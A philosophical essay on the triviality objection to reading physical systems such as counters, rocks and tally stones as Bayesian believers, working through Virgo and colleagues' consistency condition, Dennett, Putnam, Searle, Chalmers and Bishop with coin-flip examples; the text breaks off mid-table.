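# Can almost any physical system be read as holding Bayesian beliefs? The triviality objection and the proposed constraints

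## What it means to say that a physical system has Bayesian beliefs

In Bayesian statistics, a probability is a degree of belief, and Bayes' rule specifies how much new evidence should change it. Scientists now also apply these terms to physical systems such as brains. On the Bayesian brain hypothesis, as *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) summarises it, the brain stores beliefs about the body and its surroundings, and perception turns prior beliefs about how the world generally works into posterior beliefs about what is happening now. Control engineers and biologists similarly describe regulating devices and bacteria as having "internal models". Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that it is unclear whether researchers in all these fields mean the same formal object.

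Instruments cannot measure a probability directly in a neuron or a gear, so an interpreter has to decide which physical states stand for which probabilities and what those probabilities are about. The triviality objection is that if the interpreter can decide freely, almost anything, even a rock, will count as holding Bayesian beliefs, and the description will carry no information. The strength of the objection depends on exactly what the interpreter is free to choose.

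### Bayes' rule and a coin

Suppose a coin is one of two sorts that look alike. The first sort lands heads with probability 3/4, the second with probability 1/4. Which sort it is counts as the hypothesis, or hidden variable: the thing the beliefs are about, which nobody observes directly. Before any flip each sort has probability 0.5, the prior. The likelihood is the probability of each result if a given hypothesis is true, here 3/4 or 1/4. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of hypothesis h after observation s:

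P(h | s) = P(h) × P(s | h) / P(s)

P(s) is the probability of the observation, summed over the hypotheses. After one head, prior times likelihood is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for the first hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for the second. These sum to P(s) = 0.5, so the first hypothesis has a posterior of 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. This posterior becomes the prior for the next flip. A second head raises it to 0.9, and a tail then lowers it to 0.75 again.

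Each head multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by three and each tail divides them by three, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters, not the order of the flips. If the surplus is k, the probability of the first hypothesis is 1/(1 + 3^−k).

### From the coin to a machine

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) give exact definitions for moving from this calculation to a physical object. They define a machine as a set of possible internal states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule, possibly random, that gives the next state from the current state and the input. The definition does not mention belief. One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for one kind of input, which we can call heads, and down by one for the other, tails.

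To find beliefs in the counter, an interpreter adds a state mapping, which assigns a probability distribution over the hypotheses to each physical state. Virgo and colleagues call this an interpretation map. For the two coins, it maps state k to a probability of 1/(1 + 3^−k) for the first hypothesis.

| Input | State of the counter | Probability assigned to the first hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | 0.5 |
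| heads | 1 | 0.75 |
| heads | 2 | 0.9 |
| tails | 1 | 0.75 |

An interpretation consists of the state mapping and the attributed model (here the likelihoods of the two coins). To be consistent, it must assign to the next state the Bayesian posterior of the belief it assigns to the present one. The interpretation of the counter meets this condition, although the counter only adds and subtracts one and never multiplies or divides. The probabilities appear only in the mapping, which a person wrote down.

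In this example the hidden variable is fixed, because the same coin is used for every flip. Virgo and colleagues call this case Bayesian inference. Filtering is the more general case, in which the hidden variable may change between inputs and the attributed model includes a rule for how it changes. If a stranger swaps the coin for one of the other sort with probability 0.1 after each flip, a first head still raises the probability to 0.75, but the possible swap then lowers it to 0.7. A second head raises it to 0.875, compared with 0.9 for the fixed coin. The counter's physics rules out this filtering interpretation with a prior of 0.5, because a head followed by a tail returns the counter to state 0, which already stands for 0.5, while the filtering calculation gives 0.45.

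### What an interpreter may choose

It leaves a good deal open all the same. Someone who sets out to read beliefs into a physical system has at least these decisions to make:

- Where the system ends, and hence what counts as an internal state and what as an input. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, note that a full theory may need to explain how to carve a candidate system out of the universe. They restrict their own scope by starting from a system whose inputs, states and outputs are already in place.
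- The state mapping. It need not be one-to-one, so a great many physical states may share a single belief.
- The prior, which is the belief that the mapping assigns to the starting state. The counter tolerates other priors than 0.5. Start it at 0.1, adjust the mapping to match, and the same three flips give 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, again in perfect agreement with Bayes' rule.
- The likelihood and, for filtering, the rule by which the hidden variable changes. If the two coins land heads with probabilities 9/10 and 1/10, each head multiplies the odds by nine, and a suitable mapping takes the counter from 0.5 to 0.9, then to about 0.988, then back to 0.9.
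- For a system that acts, its goals. One may state them as a loss function, which gives the cost of each kind of error, or as a utility function, which gives the same information as a gain. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, describe a thermostat whose "good" states are those with the room between 19 and 25 °C, and they are explicit that the observer, not the physics, supplies the word "good".

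These decisions constrain one another. The mapping that works for the 3/4 coin fails for the 9/10 coin, because it assigns 0.75 to a state where Bayes' rule now gives 0.9. Biehl and Virgo therefore describe the mapping as "not completely arbitrary". An interpreter who changes one part usually has to adjust another, and the question is how often such an adjustment is possible.

On these definitions, whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on how the machine's states respond to inputs, not on where the inputs actually come from, so the real coin does not settle the likelihood. Suppose someone feeds the counter heads, tails, heads, tails endlessly. Its state alternates between 1 and 0, and the attributed belief alternates between 0.75 and 0.5. Every step obeys Bayes' rule, and the beliefs are consistent. But they are wrong, because they rest on a model in which the inputs are independent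 flips of one biased coin. More data will never reveal the regularity, because neither hypothesis allows for it.

Virgo and colleagues want to allow the model attributed to a system to be wrong about its environment. A system that draws sound conclusions in one environment may end up in another where the same inferences fail, and an account of belief should allow for such errors. But this means we can no longer check an interpretation by asking whether the attributed model resembles anything outside the system, a test many people would have relied on. The free energy principle, a theory that describes living and other systems as if they inferred the causes of their inputs, in its original form instead derives the model from the actual environment.

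### The triviality objection in premises

With the choices listed, the objection takes this form:

1. To say that a physical system has Bayesian beliefs is to say that, under some interpretation, its states change as Bayes' rule requires.
2. The interpreter may choose every part of the interpretation, and may do so after seeing how the system behaves.
3. With that much freedom, one can find such an interpretation for almost any physical system.
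4. A description that one can fit to almost any system, whatever the system does, tells us nothing about the particular system to which we apply it.
5. Therefore, to say that a physical system has Bayesian beliefs tells us nothing about it.

Before the Bayesian version of this argument appeared, Hilary Putnam and John Searle used similar reasoning against the idea that a brain is special because it computes. The Bayesian argument is valid or close to it, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Some writers set stricter conditions for belief than premise 1 does. Others restrict the choices in premise 2, by fixing the model in advance or taking it from the environment. The work on consistency casts doubt on premise 3, since a fixed set of states and transitions is not consistent with every interpretation.

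### Three claims that often run together

People who call a Bayesian description trivial may be making any of three complaints, and each needs a separate answer.

The weakest claim is that some interpretation always exists. This is true because, as Virgo and colleagues observe, every machine has an interpretation with a trivial model, one with nothing to find out. The attributed belief is then the same in every state, so nothing is ever learned. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a comparable result for systems that act in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They show that every system in their framework can be read in terms of goals and beliefs, though the reading may be trivial. The objector needs the stronger claim that a *non-trivial* interpretation always exists, and for exact Bayesian updating that is false of a large class of machines. There are also cases in between. Baltieri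 and colleagues show that a regulator which meets the standard assumptions of control theory has a Bayesian reading in which the belief changes over time to follow a changing world, but never in response to input.

A second complaint is that many interpretations fit equally well. The counter is an example, since it can be read with different priors and different coins. McGregor and colleagues regard this lack of uniqueness as a strength of their approach, because they hold that we can choose how to read a system as well as whether to. Whether it is a problem depends on what the rival readings have in common. All consistent readings of the counter must assign the same belief after heads-then-tails as before it, because the counter is back in the same state. This is a fact about the device that holds under every choice of prior. However, the dynamics do not fix a specific degree of belief,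 such as the counter being "75 per cent sure".

The remaining objection is that a Bayesian interpretation explains nothing, whether or not other interpretations also fit. Critics of Bayesian psychology make this objection when they call its models just-so stories, written to match results already known. The existence of rival interpretations does not prove them right, since physicists can put the origin of their coordinates anywhere and still explain things. Uniqueness would not prove them wrong either, because the only interpretation that fits could still just restate the data. Formal consistency is little help here, as McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can identify which attributions are permissible but cannot rank one as better or more natural than another.

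### Dennett's intentional stance

The best-known attempt at such a standard is in *True Believers*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), which distinguishes three strategies for predicting what an object will do. The physical stance uses the object's physical makeup and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores that makeup and assumes that the object will work as designed, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do. The intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and then what it ought to desire, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. For Dennett, a believer is simply a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively.

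Dennett anticipated the triviality objection with the example of a lectern in a lecture hall. If the lectern believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there, it would be rational for it to stay put, which it does. Dennett replies that the intentional stance gives us no predictive power here that we lacked before, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and "tailored the beliefs and desires to fit". In chess, by contrast, a position may allow very many legal moves, and someone who assumes that the opponent knows the game and wants to win can narrow them to perhaps half a dozen before the opponent moves. The reply leaves premise 3 unchanged and adds to premise 1 a requirement that attributing beliefs and desires should help us predict what we could not predict without them.

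Whether a system has beliefs might then depend on who is doing the predicting. Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could forecast human behaviour particle by particle, without mentioning beliefs. From their point of view, people might not be believers. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with indefinitely many different finger movements and sounds, all with much the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires groups them together. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* develops a similar thought as a "unity condition", under which talk of what an animal wants and thinks is worthwhile when it unites many ways of seeking food, set off by different sensory inputs, that no single chemical explanation covers. This condition seems to me better than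 predictive success alone, because it depends less on how much physics the observer knows.

A thermostat, whose one switch accounts for everything it does, gains little from such talk.

Dennett uses the thermostat to show that fewer interpretations fit a system as it becomes more complex. One might say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so nothing in the device makes its states about temperature. If the thermostat also had an eye that could detect shivering occupants, enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to order fuel, each addition would rule out more interpretations, until only one was left in practice, though never in principle. On this view, the problem of multiple interpretations is worst for the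 simplest systems, though Dennett allows that even for people, two rival interpretations may work about equally well.

Biehl and Virgo take their inspiration from Dennett but apply a different test. Dennett asks whether attributing beliefs to a system improves prediction, whereas they assume full knowledge of the system's physical dynamics and ask whether these are consistent with rational belief. The two tests can give different results. The counter passes the consistency test, but anyone who knows that it counts can predict it perfectly without mentioning coins. Conversely, the intentional stance predicts people well, although nobody updates their beliefs as exactly as the consistency condition requires.

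### As-if attribution and realism

An as-if attribution describes a system as though it had beliefs and leaves open whether it has them in any further sense. McGregor and colleagues take this approach when they seek a theory of the sense in which even a thermostat behaves like an agent, without taking a position on whether "true" agency requires more. In their work on regulators, Virgo and colleagues hold that the attributed beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, and that another observer might attribute different ones. They add that the patterns in the system's dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

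Realists about belief require more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of a representational picture, in which a believer typically has something in the head that represents the believed fact and helps to cause behaviour. The entry places soft instrumentalism between this view and the denial that beliefs exist. Soft instrumentalists hold that beliefs are real in the way the equator is. The equator is not a visible line on the ground, but it can still be true that a country lies on it. Dennett calls his own position a milder sort of realism, on which we are free to adopt the intentional stance but how well it then works is an objective fact. The dispute also affects what people expect from science. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that philosophers who define belief by causal roles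 that psychology has yet to discover tend to favour a scientific study of it, while those who define it by common-sense generalisations tend towards scepticism.

A realist can reject premise 1 of the triviality objection, since a mapping that somebody could write down is not yet a representation in the system. But the realist must then explain what makes a physical state represent one probability and not another. Fred Dretske proposed, roughly, that a state represents a fact when it belongs to a subsystem whose function is to enter that state only if the fact holds. On this view, what the counter represents depends on its history, because one engineer might have built it to tell two kinds of coin apart and another might have built an identical device to keep score in a game. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that wider facts, such as a designer's intention or natural selection,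 could determine which interpretation applies when the internal dynamics are compatible with more than one.

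## A rock: choosing which physical states count as which beliefs

The best-known triviality argument concerns computation, not probability. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) credits Hilary Putnam with having done more than any other philosopher to establish the view that mental states are computational states. Putnam later turned against that view in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he presented a theorem that Scheutz quotes in *Do Walls Compute After All?*: "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". An open system is one that its surroundings can affect. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a table that specifies which state follows which. If the theorem is true, a rock runs every program that a brain could run. The same steps give a rock Bayesian beliefs. Most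 replies to Putnam try to restrict which physical states can count as which computational states.

### Putnam's construction

Putnam starts from the physical principle that an ordinary system is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity keep reaching it from outside, some from sources that act as natural clocks. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, accepts the principle for the sake of argument, though he notes that signals from several sources might cancel out.

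We can divide a rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals and group all the exact states it passes through in each interval into one region, giving regions s1 to s7. No two regions overlap, because no exact state recurs. Over the same seven intervals, a simple automaton that alternates between two states runs A, B, A, B, A, B, A. If we define the physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and b as "s2 or s4 or s6", the rock passes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, in step with the automaton.

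The same method works for any automaton, however complicated. We list the states it runs through, match them in order to the regions of the rock, and use "or" to join all the regions matched to the same abstract state.

John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a less technical argument. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 2002), an address first published in 1990, he asserts that the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall, he says, runs every program, including any that the brain runs. Jack Copeland later supplied a proof, which Scheutz summarises. One records what each register of a real computer contains at every step while it runs Wordstar, then picks out parts of the wall to stand for the registers and uses the record to label their states at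 each moment.

### The rock and the two coins

We can give a rock beliefs about the two coins using the same prior and likelihoods as for the counter. We only need to be free to choose the state mapping. Someone flips the coin near the rock and gets heads, heads and tails, so the probabilities are the same as before. Over the same period, the rock's states fall into four regions, r1 to r4.

| Flip | State of the rock | Probability assigned to the first hypothesis |
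|---|---|---|
| none yet | r1 | 0.5 |
| heads | r2 | 0.75 |
| heads | r3 | 0.9 |
| tails | r4 | 0.75 |

The second and fourth regions share a value, so the interpreter joins them and lets "r2 or r4" stand for 0.75. Every step in the table now agrees with Bayes' rule, as it did for the counter.

Some critics object that the joined state, "r2 or r4", is not a natural physical state. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it. The definition of a state mapping doesn't support it either, since it allows any number of physical states to share one belief.

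A better objection is that someone had to work out the posteriors before filling in the last column. Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, argues that a list of consecutive integers would serve as well as a rock. One can pair each step of any computation with the next integer, but the computing happens wherever someone works out the pairs. A commenter on the post replied that the pairing does nothing to the object and need not exist on paper, so if the right sequence of states were enough for a mind, the rock would have one whether or not anyone had done the calculations. That reply is fair if the aim is to test a theory of mind, but it is less useful to someone who wants to say what the rock believes, because that person has to produce the mapping and can do so only by already knowing the answers.

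Suppose that at noon, before any flip, the interpreter must assign the values 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.75 to whatever states the rock will be in at each stage. Those values will be right only if the coin lands heads, heads, tails, which has a probability of about 0.09 under the stated prior and likelihoods. A single mapping for the counter is right for all eight possible results of three flips.

If tails had come second, the probability should have gone from 0.75 back to 0.5. If the coin has no effect on the rock, the rock would still have entered r3, which stands for 0.9. If the coin does affect the rock, through sound or reflected light, the rock would have entered a different exact state, which the mapping doesn't cover. The mapping also can't be reused the next day, because the construction relies on the system never repeating a state, and so the rock will never return to any of the four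 regions.

### Chalmers's reply: what the system would have done

Chalmers builds his reply on cases like the missing tail. In his account, a system implements an automaton only if its states follow one another lawfully. If the system were in a state that stands for P, however it got there, it would have to go on to a state that stands for P's successor. This requirement, called counterfactual robustness, means that the mapping must hold for states and inputs that could have occurred but did not. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of multiplication. One run that maps onto 3 × 3 = 9 is not enough for a device to count as multiplying, because the device would also have to give the right products reliably for other inputs.

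Putnam's rock fails this requirement even for the states it actually passes through. Had a lorry driven past at 12:02, the rock might have ended up in a state outside the prescribed sequence. Putnam argued that a mathematically omniscient being could deduce what the rock does next from its present state. Chalmers points out that this being would also need to know everything that acts on the rock during the following interval, and Putnam is not entitled to assume that knowledge. The rock also fails for states that never come up. If the automaton's table includes a transition from C to D, but the run only alternates between A and B, then no physical states correspond to C and D. Putnam has matched only the states of a single run, which Chalmers calls a trace, rather than the whole automaton.

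Putnam had briefly answered an objection of this type by saying that counterfactuals depend on how similar one possible world is to another, and that similarity is a vaguer notion than the one he was trying to explain. Chalmers replies that he needs no measure of similarity. He requires only that the system go on to the second state in all or most situations in which it is in the first, which is what one would require of any law of nature.

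He then shows that a rock can easily meet the requirement if the automaton takes no inputs. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably runs through a sequence of states whatever happens around it (radioactive decay might do). Suppose it also contains a dial, a part with many possible settings that stays wherever someone puts it, such as a mark on the surface. Let [i, j] be the state in which the clock is at i and the dial at j, and let the dial be at 1 on the actual run. We match [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on to the states that the automaton runs through from its starting state. If this leaves out some abstract state P, we match [1, 2] to P and [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on to the states that follow P. We repeat this with new dial settings until every abstract state is matched. Every transition in the table then has a physical counterpart that would occur whenever the system was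 in the relevant state. So every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, and probably most physical systems have both.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong tool for describing minds, because their states can only follow one another in fixed sequences. They are wrong for describing Bayesian belief for the same reason. With a clock inside, the rock goes reliably through states labelled 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.75, with or without the lorry, and further dial settings provide states for values that this run never reaches. This sequence of probabilities is lawful, but it takes no account of evidence, because the clock moves from its second state to its third whatever the coin does. If tails comes second, the label still changes from 0.75 to 0.9, where Bayes' rule gives 0.5.

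Scheutz tries to extend Putnam's construction to automata that take inputs, treating the boundary of the object as the place where inputs arrive. The boundary is never in the same state twice either, so its state in each interval can stand for whichever input the automaton receives at that step. He doubts that a theory of implementation should require counterfactuals, because a real PC also stops working properly in a strong magnetic field. And since his labelling exists only for a particular string of inputs, he regards the requirement as vacuously met. Neither point helps the Bayesian rock. Chalmers is willing to make an exception for extraordinary surroundings, but a coin landing tails is not extraordinary. A Bayesian interpretation also has a single state mapping that must cover every string of flips, whereas Scheutz's labelling must be drawn up afresh for each string. Scheutz does not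 side with Searle in the end, but concludes that an adequate theory of implementation is still missing.

### A stone that keeps a tally

Chalmers's requirement excludes an ordinary rock, but adding a dial and an input memory to a system brings the problem back. An input memory, in his terms, is a part of a system that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. He proves that any system with both parts implements every finite automaton whose outputs depend on its inputs in the same way. In his example, one device answers 0 to every number, while another tests whether each number is prime and then answers 0 either way. Oddly, the first device implements the second once it has a dial and an input memory.

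A stone can be read as holding beliefs about a coin if someone scratches H or T into it after each flip. The posterior depends only on the prior, the likelihoods and the sequence of flips. Since each sequence leaves different scratches, the interpreter can assign each set of scratches the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for that sequence. HHT gets 0.75. If the second flip had been tails, the scratches after two flips would be HT, which gets 0.5. The mapping is therefore counterfactually robust, and the interpreter can write it down before the first flip.

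This way of interpreting the stone also fits any model that gives the flips that occur a nonzero probability. The interpreter can replace the coins with a pair that land heads with probabilities 9/10 and 1/10, and assign 0.9 to a single H instead of 0.75. The interpreter can also fit the model in which the stranger secretly swaps the coins. The counter could not fit that model, but the tally has separate states for HT and TH, so the interpreter can assign 0.45 to the first and 0.55 to the second. Chalmers's condition on outputs, which limits his theorem considerably, does not constrain the interpretation here because the stone has no outputs.

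Requiring counterfactual robustness therefore stops us from labeling states after the fact, but we can still choose the model as freely as before for any system that keeps a complete record of its inputs. The strong form of the triviality objection's third premise is true for these systems, because they always have a non-trivial Bayesian interpretation in which beliefs change in response to evidence. The counter has fewer interpretations because it doesn't record the order of the flips.

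An unmarked rock counts as a record of whether a coin showed heads or tails only if every state the rock could be in after heads, with or without disturbance from lorries and draughts, is distinct from every state it could be in after tails. Light from the coin differs a little between the two cases, so the exact state of a nearby rock presumably differs afterwards as well, but a difference on one occasion doesn't show that the states are always distinct. Putnam's construction gives us no reason to expect that they are.

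### Separate parts for separate quantities

Chalmers finds the result about input memories counterintuitive and attributes it to the abstract states' lack of internal structure. He therefore introduces combinatorial states, which consist of several parts, each with its own possible values. The table gives the next value of each part in terms of the previous values and the inputs. A system implements such an automaton only if each part corresponds to a separate physical region and the transitions follow the table for every combination of values. Without separate regions, an interpreter could define each "part" as a long disjunction of states of the whole system, and the added structure would impose no further constraint.

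To try this on the tally stone, suppose someone attributes to it a calculation with two quantities, the current odds on the first hypothesis and the factor by which a head multiplies those odds. The factor is 3 for the original coins and 9 for the more biased pair. The row of scratches stands for the odds, and a pebble in one of two hollows stands for the factor. If the odds start even and one flip lands heads, they should become 3 to 1 (a probability of 0.75) when the pebble is in the first hollow, and 9 to 1 (0.9) when it is in the second. But the row of scratches is a single H in both cases, and it cannot stand for both values, so the interpretation fails. It would have worked if the interpreter could have mapped the scratches and pebble together onto one belief.

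Whoever keeps the tally can get round this by scratching the pebble's position beside each H or T, so that the row alone determines the odds. Chalmers considers repairs of this sort and finds them hopelessly impractical in general, because each part has to record the previous state of every part. With three parts, the records triple in length at every step and are about 5 × 10^47 times as long after 100 steps, so the system outgrows the known universe. This calculation assumes that every part has to keep track of all the others. On the stone, only the odds depend on the factor, and the factor never changes, so each flip adds the same few scratches. Chalmers's requirement is therefore much better at excluding false readings of elaborate models than of small ones like this.

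He acknowledges other weaknesses. The exponentially growing systems remain logically possible. He would like to exclude them with a further condition, perhaps that a uniform mechanism underlies each transition, but he does not work one out. Requiring separate regions may also be too strict, since computers with virtual memory move the same item of data from place to place.

The requirement is a poor fit for belief for another reason. The counter satisfies the consistency condition even though it has no region for the prior or the factor of 3, which exist only in the interpretation. Separate parts matter for the claim that a system *carries out* a Bayesian calculation, for example that one group of neurons encodes the prior, another the likelihood, and a third their product. The weaker claim that a system's states can stand for Bayesian beliefs doesn't require them.

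Searle accepts that a tighter definition of computation, one that requires causal relations among program states, could probably prevent the result that everything computes everything. He thinks the main problem would remain, because being a symbol is not a physical property like mass. In his view, a physical state is computational only relative to someone who assigns it a role. Bishop and Nasuto give the example of an electronic gate whose output is 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", but "or" if 0 volts means "true". We can reinterpret the counter in the same way by renaming its inputs, so that it goes up for tails. State 1 then stands for a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.75, and every counterfactual still holds.

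This is a good argument that a system need not have a unique interpretation, but it gives little support to triviality. As Chalmers says of computation, a system may satisfy several descriptions even though most descriptions are false of it. Bishop and Nasuto note that fewer readings are compatible with a logical system as it becomes more complex, as Dennett found with his thermostat. But causal tests do not guarantee that triviality is avoided if the mapping is otherwise unrestricted. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a proof that triviality can return even when the mapping must predict the effects of interventions on internal states.

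### Bishop: unused alternatives cannot affect experience

In *Dancing with Pixies*, which is about consciousness, Bishop concedes that Putnam's rock matches only one run of an automaton but argues that one run is enough. He begins with Alan Turing's example of a machine, a wheel that rotates through three positions, one each second, unless a brake holds it. The wheel's next position depends on the brake, so a diagram of its possible behaviour branches. But once we specify what the brake does over a given period, only one path remains, and a simple counting device can follow that path under Putnam's mapping.

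Suppose a robot's program gives it experiences, and the inputs it receives between being switched on and off are fixed. Its computational states then also form a single path. If the robot has experiences purely because it passes through those states, then the counting device has them too, and so does every open physical system, with "little pixies dancing everywhere". Bishop considers this absurd and concludes that computation is not sufficient for experience.

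The obvious objection is that the counting device lacks the robot's ability to respond to other inputs. Bishop replies with a series of robots. The first has the full program and reports seeing a red square. Each later robot has one more branch deleted that this run does not take, until the last has only a single sequence of transitions. All the robots go through the same states on this run. If the last has no experience of red, the experience must have faded or vanished along the way, even though only unused branches were removed. Bishop thinks that only a non-physical influence could explain that.

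David Chalmers objected in conversation that the last robot is insensitive to its input and behaves like clockwork. Bishop responds by imagining damage to the first robot that leaves its image store permanently showing red. That robot is also insensitive to the colours in front of it, but its program reads the same data as before, so its experience should be the same. I do not find this reply convincing, because the damaged robot's program would still behave differently if the image store held something else. Chalmers had already made this point in 1996 about a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed. That person's visual cortex would still respond to stimulation, so we only need to draw the boundary of the system further in.

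Tim Maudlin raised a related problem in 1989 when he asked why machinery that stays idle should make any difference to present consciousness. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes that whatever supports the unrealised alternatives must itself be active in producing the current state. The counter meets this condition, since a head moves forward the same wheel that a tail would have moved back. The tally stone seems to fail it, because the old scratches play no part in making a new one. The condition would therefore separate two objects that counterfactual robustness alone treats alike. A theory of belief could adopt it, though the Bayesian definitions don't require it.

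Even if Bishop's argument is right about experience, it does not show that a system can hold a belief regardless of what it would have done in other circumstances, and he comes close to saying so. He discusses an automaton that recognises whether a string of symbols belongs to a language. An objector pointed out that recognition depends on what the automaton would have done with other strings. Bishop replies that recognition may or may not require this, but having an experience does not.

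Attributing a Bayesian belief, like attributing recognition, depends on how the system would respond to other inputs. Suppose a counter has received two heads, and its state stands for 0.9. An engineer then removes the part that would move the counter down, which it has not yet used. The counter is still in state 2, but a tail would now leave it there, whereas Bayes' rule takes 0.9 down to 0.75. The old interpretation no longer fits, although nothing that happened on this run has changed. Similarly, a bathroom scale jammed at 70 kilograms does not weigh a 70-kilogram person who steps on it. Someone who holds that only conscious beings have beliefs will want to tie the question of belief to the question of consciousness, but that is an additional thesis about belief. Bishop and Nasuto also direct their restatement of the pixies argument at phenomenal consciousness, meaning what it feels like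 to see, hear or think.

### Accepting the liberal mapping

One can also accept Putnam's mapping and dispute what follows from it. The mapping threatens computational theories of mind only when combined with what Chalmers calls computational sufficiency, the thesis that anything that implements the right automaton has a mind. Without this thesis, we can say that a rock implements every automaton and attach no importance to it, just as engineers can design circuits without considering which computations could be read into a wall.

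On this approach, cognitive scientists begin with capacities such as using language or planning, and look for a computational description that explains them, fits the known mechanisms of the brain and predicts new behaviour. A rock has no such capacities, so the computations one can read into it have nothing to explain. The mapping is still restricted, but by a particular research project rather than by the definition of implementation. Geiger and colleagues are similarly inclined to accept a very permissive definition of implementation, and they hold that a good computational explanation should also help to predict what a system will do in circumstances nobody has yet observed. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that even if everything implements everything, the claim that a system implements a specific model is far from trivial once the context has settled how to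 regard that system.

Applied to belief, this reply means that the triviality objection is right about the claim that some Bayesian interpretation exists, but that scientists usually mean something stronger. The tally stone has thousands of interpretations, and none helps to explain anything, because we already know why each scratch is there. The reply is close to Dennett's remark about the lectern, and it suits people who want only as-if attributions. A realist will find it evasive, since it gives no basis for saying that one system has beliefs and another does not, apart from what someone hopes to explain. The approach does not help with consciousness, because whether a rock is in pain can hardly depend on anyone's research interests.

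## Three small machines: what Bayes' rule forbids and what it leaves open

Most devices, unlike the stone with a scratch for every flip, can reach the same state by different sequences of flips. That state can stand for only one belief, but Bayes' rule may require different beliefs after different sequences. Virgo and colleagues turn this conflict into an exact test and illustrate it with three small machines. Two of them count flips, and the third has three states.

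### The consistency condition

Take a machine with separate, countable states and inputs, and a hidden variable that stays fixed, such as the bias of one coin. An interpretation is consistent if this equation holds for every hypothesis h whenever the machine can go from state y to state y′ on input s:

P(h | y) × P(s | h) = P(s | y) × P(h | y′)

P(h | y) and P(h | y′) are the probabilities that the state mapping assigns to h in state y and in the new state y′. P(s | h) is the likelihood. P(s | y) is the predicted probability of the input, the sum of the left-hand side over all hypotheses. Dividing both sides by P(s | y) gives Bayes' rule in its usual form.

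When the counter with coins of 3/4 and 1/4 gets a head in state 1, the left-hand side is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The predicted probability of that head is 0.625, and state 2 stands for 0.9, so the right-hand side is 0.625 × 0.9, which is also 0.5625.

The equation must hold for every state and every input, including inputs the machine never receives, so it has the counterfactual robustness that Putnam's mapping lacked.

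### A counter of heads minus tails

With the 3/4 and 1/4 coins and even odds at the start, a surplus of k heads on the counter stands for odds of 3^k to 1 on the first hypothesis. The condition holds in every state, because a head turns 3^k into 3^(k+1) and a tail turns it into 3^(k−1). With coins of 0.9 and 0.1, 9^k takes the place of 3^k. (The two probabilities that Virgo and colleagues print for this machine add up to a half, apparently through a slip, but the correct ones follow directly from Bayes' rule.)

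Not every pair of coins will do. Let heads have probability p under the first hypothesis and q under the second. A head multiplies the odds by p/q, and a tail multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q). A head followed by a tail brings the counter back to its old state, so the two factors must cancel:

p(1 − p) = q(1 − q), or equivalently (p − q)(1 − p − q) = 0

Either q = p, in which case the flips carry no information about which coin it is, or q = 1 − p. The counter therefore cannot be read as holding beliefs about whether the coin is a 3/4 coin or a 1/2 coin, whatever prior the interpreter chooses. The interpreter is still free to choose the prior odds and p.

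A Bayesian reading of the counter cannot include a fair coin as a third possibility either. If coins with a 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 chance of heads each start with probability 1/3, a head and a tail raise the fair coin's probability to 0.4, because the fair coin is the most likely of the three to produce one of each. But those two tosses return the counter to zero, which already represents a probability of 1/3 for the fair coin.

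### A machine that keeps both counts

The second machine stores heads and tails separately, as a pair (i, j) of positive whole numbers. A head raises i by one, and a tail raises j by one. The hypotheses can be all the possible values of a coin's probability of heads, x, between 0 and 1. The belief in state (i, j) is a curve over those values, called a Beta distribution, whose height is proportional to x^(i−1) × (1 − x)^(j−1). The likelihood of a head is x, so a head multiplies the curve by x, which gives the curve for (i + 1, j). A tail multiplies it by 1 − x, which gives the curve for (i, j + 1). The condition therefore holds in every state.

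The same machine can take over the first machine's interpretation. The difference i − j is exactly what the first machine stores, so the interpreter can assign to (i, j) whatever belief the first machine has at k = i − j. If the machine starts at (1, 1), three flips give:

| Latest flip | State | Two coins: probability of the first | Any bias: expected chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
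| heads | (2, 1) | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| heads | (3, 1) | 0.9 | 0.75 |
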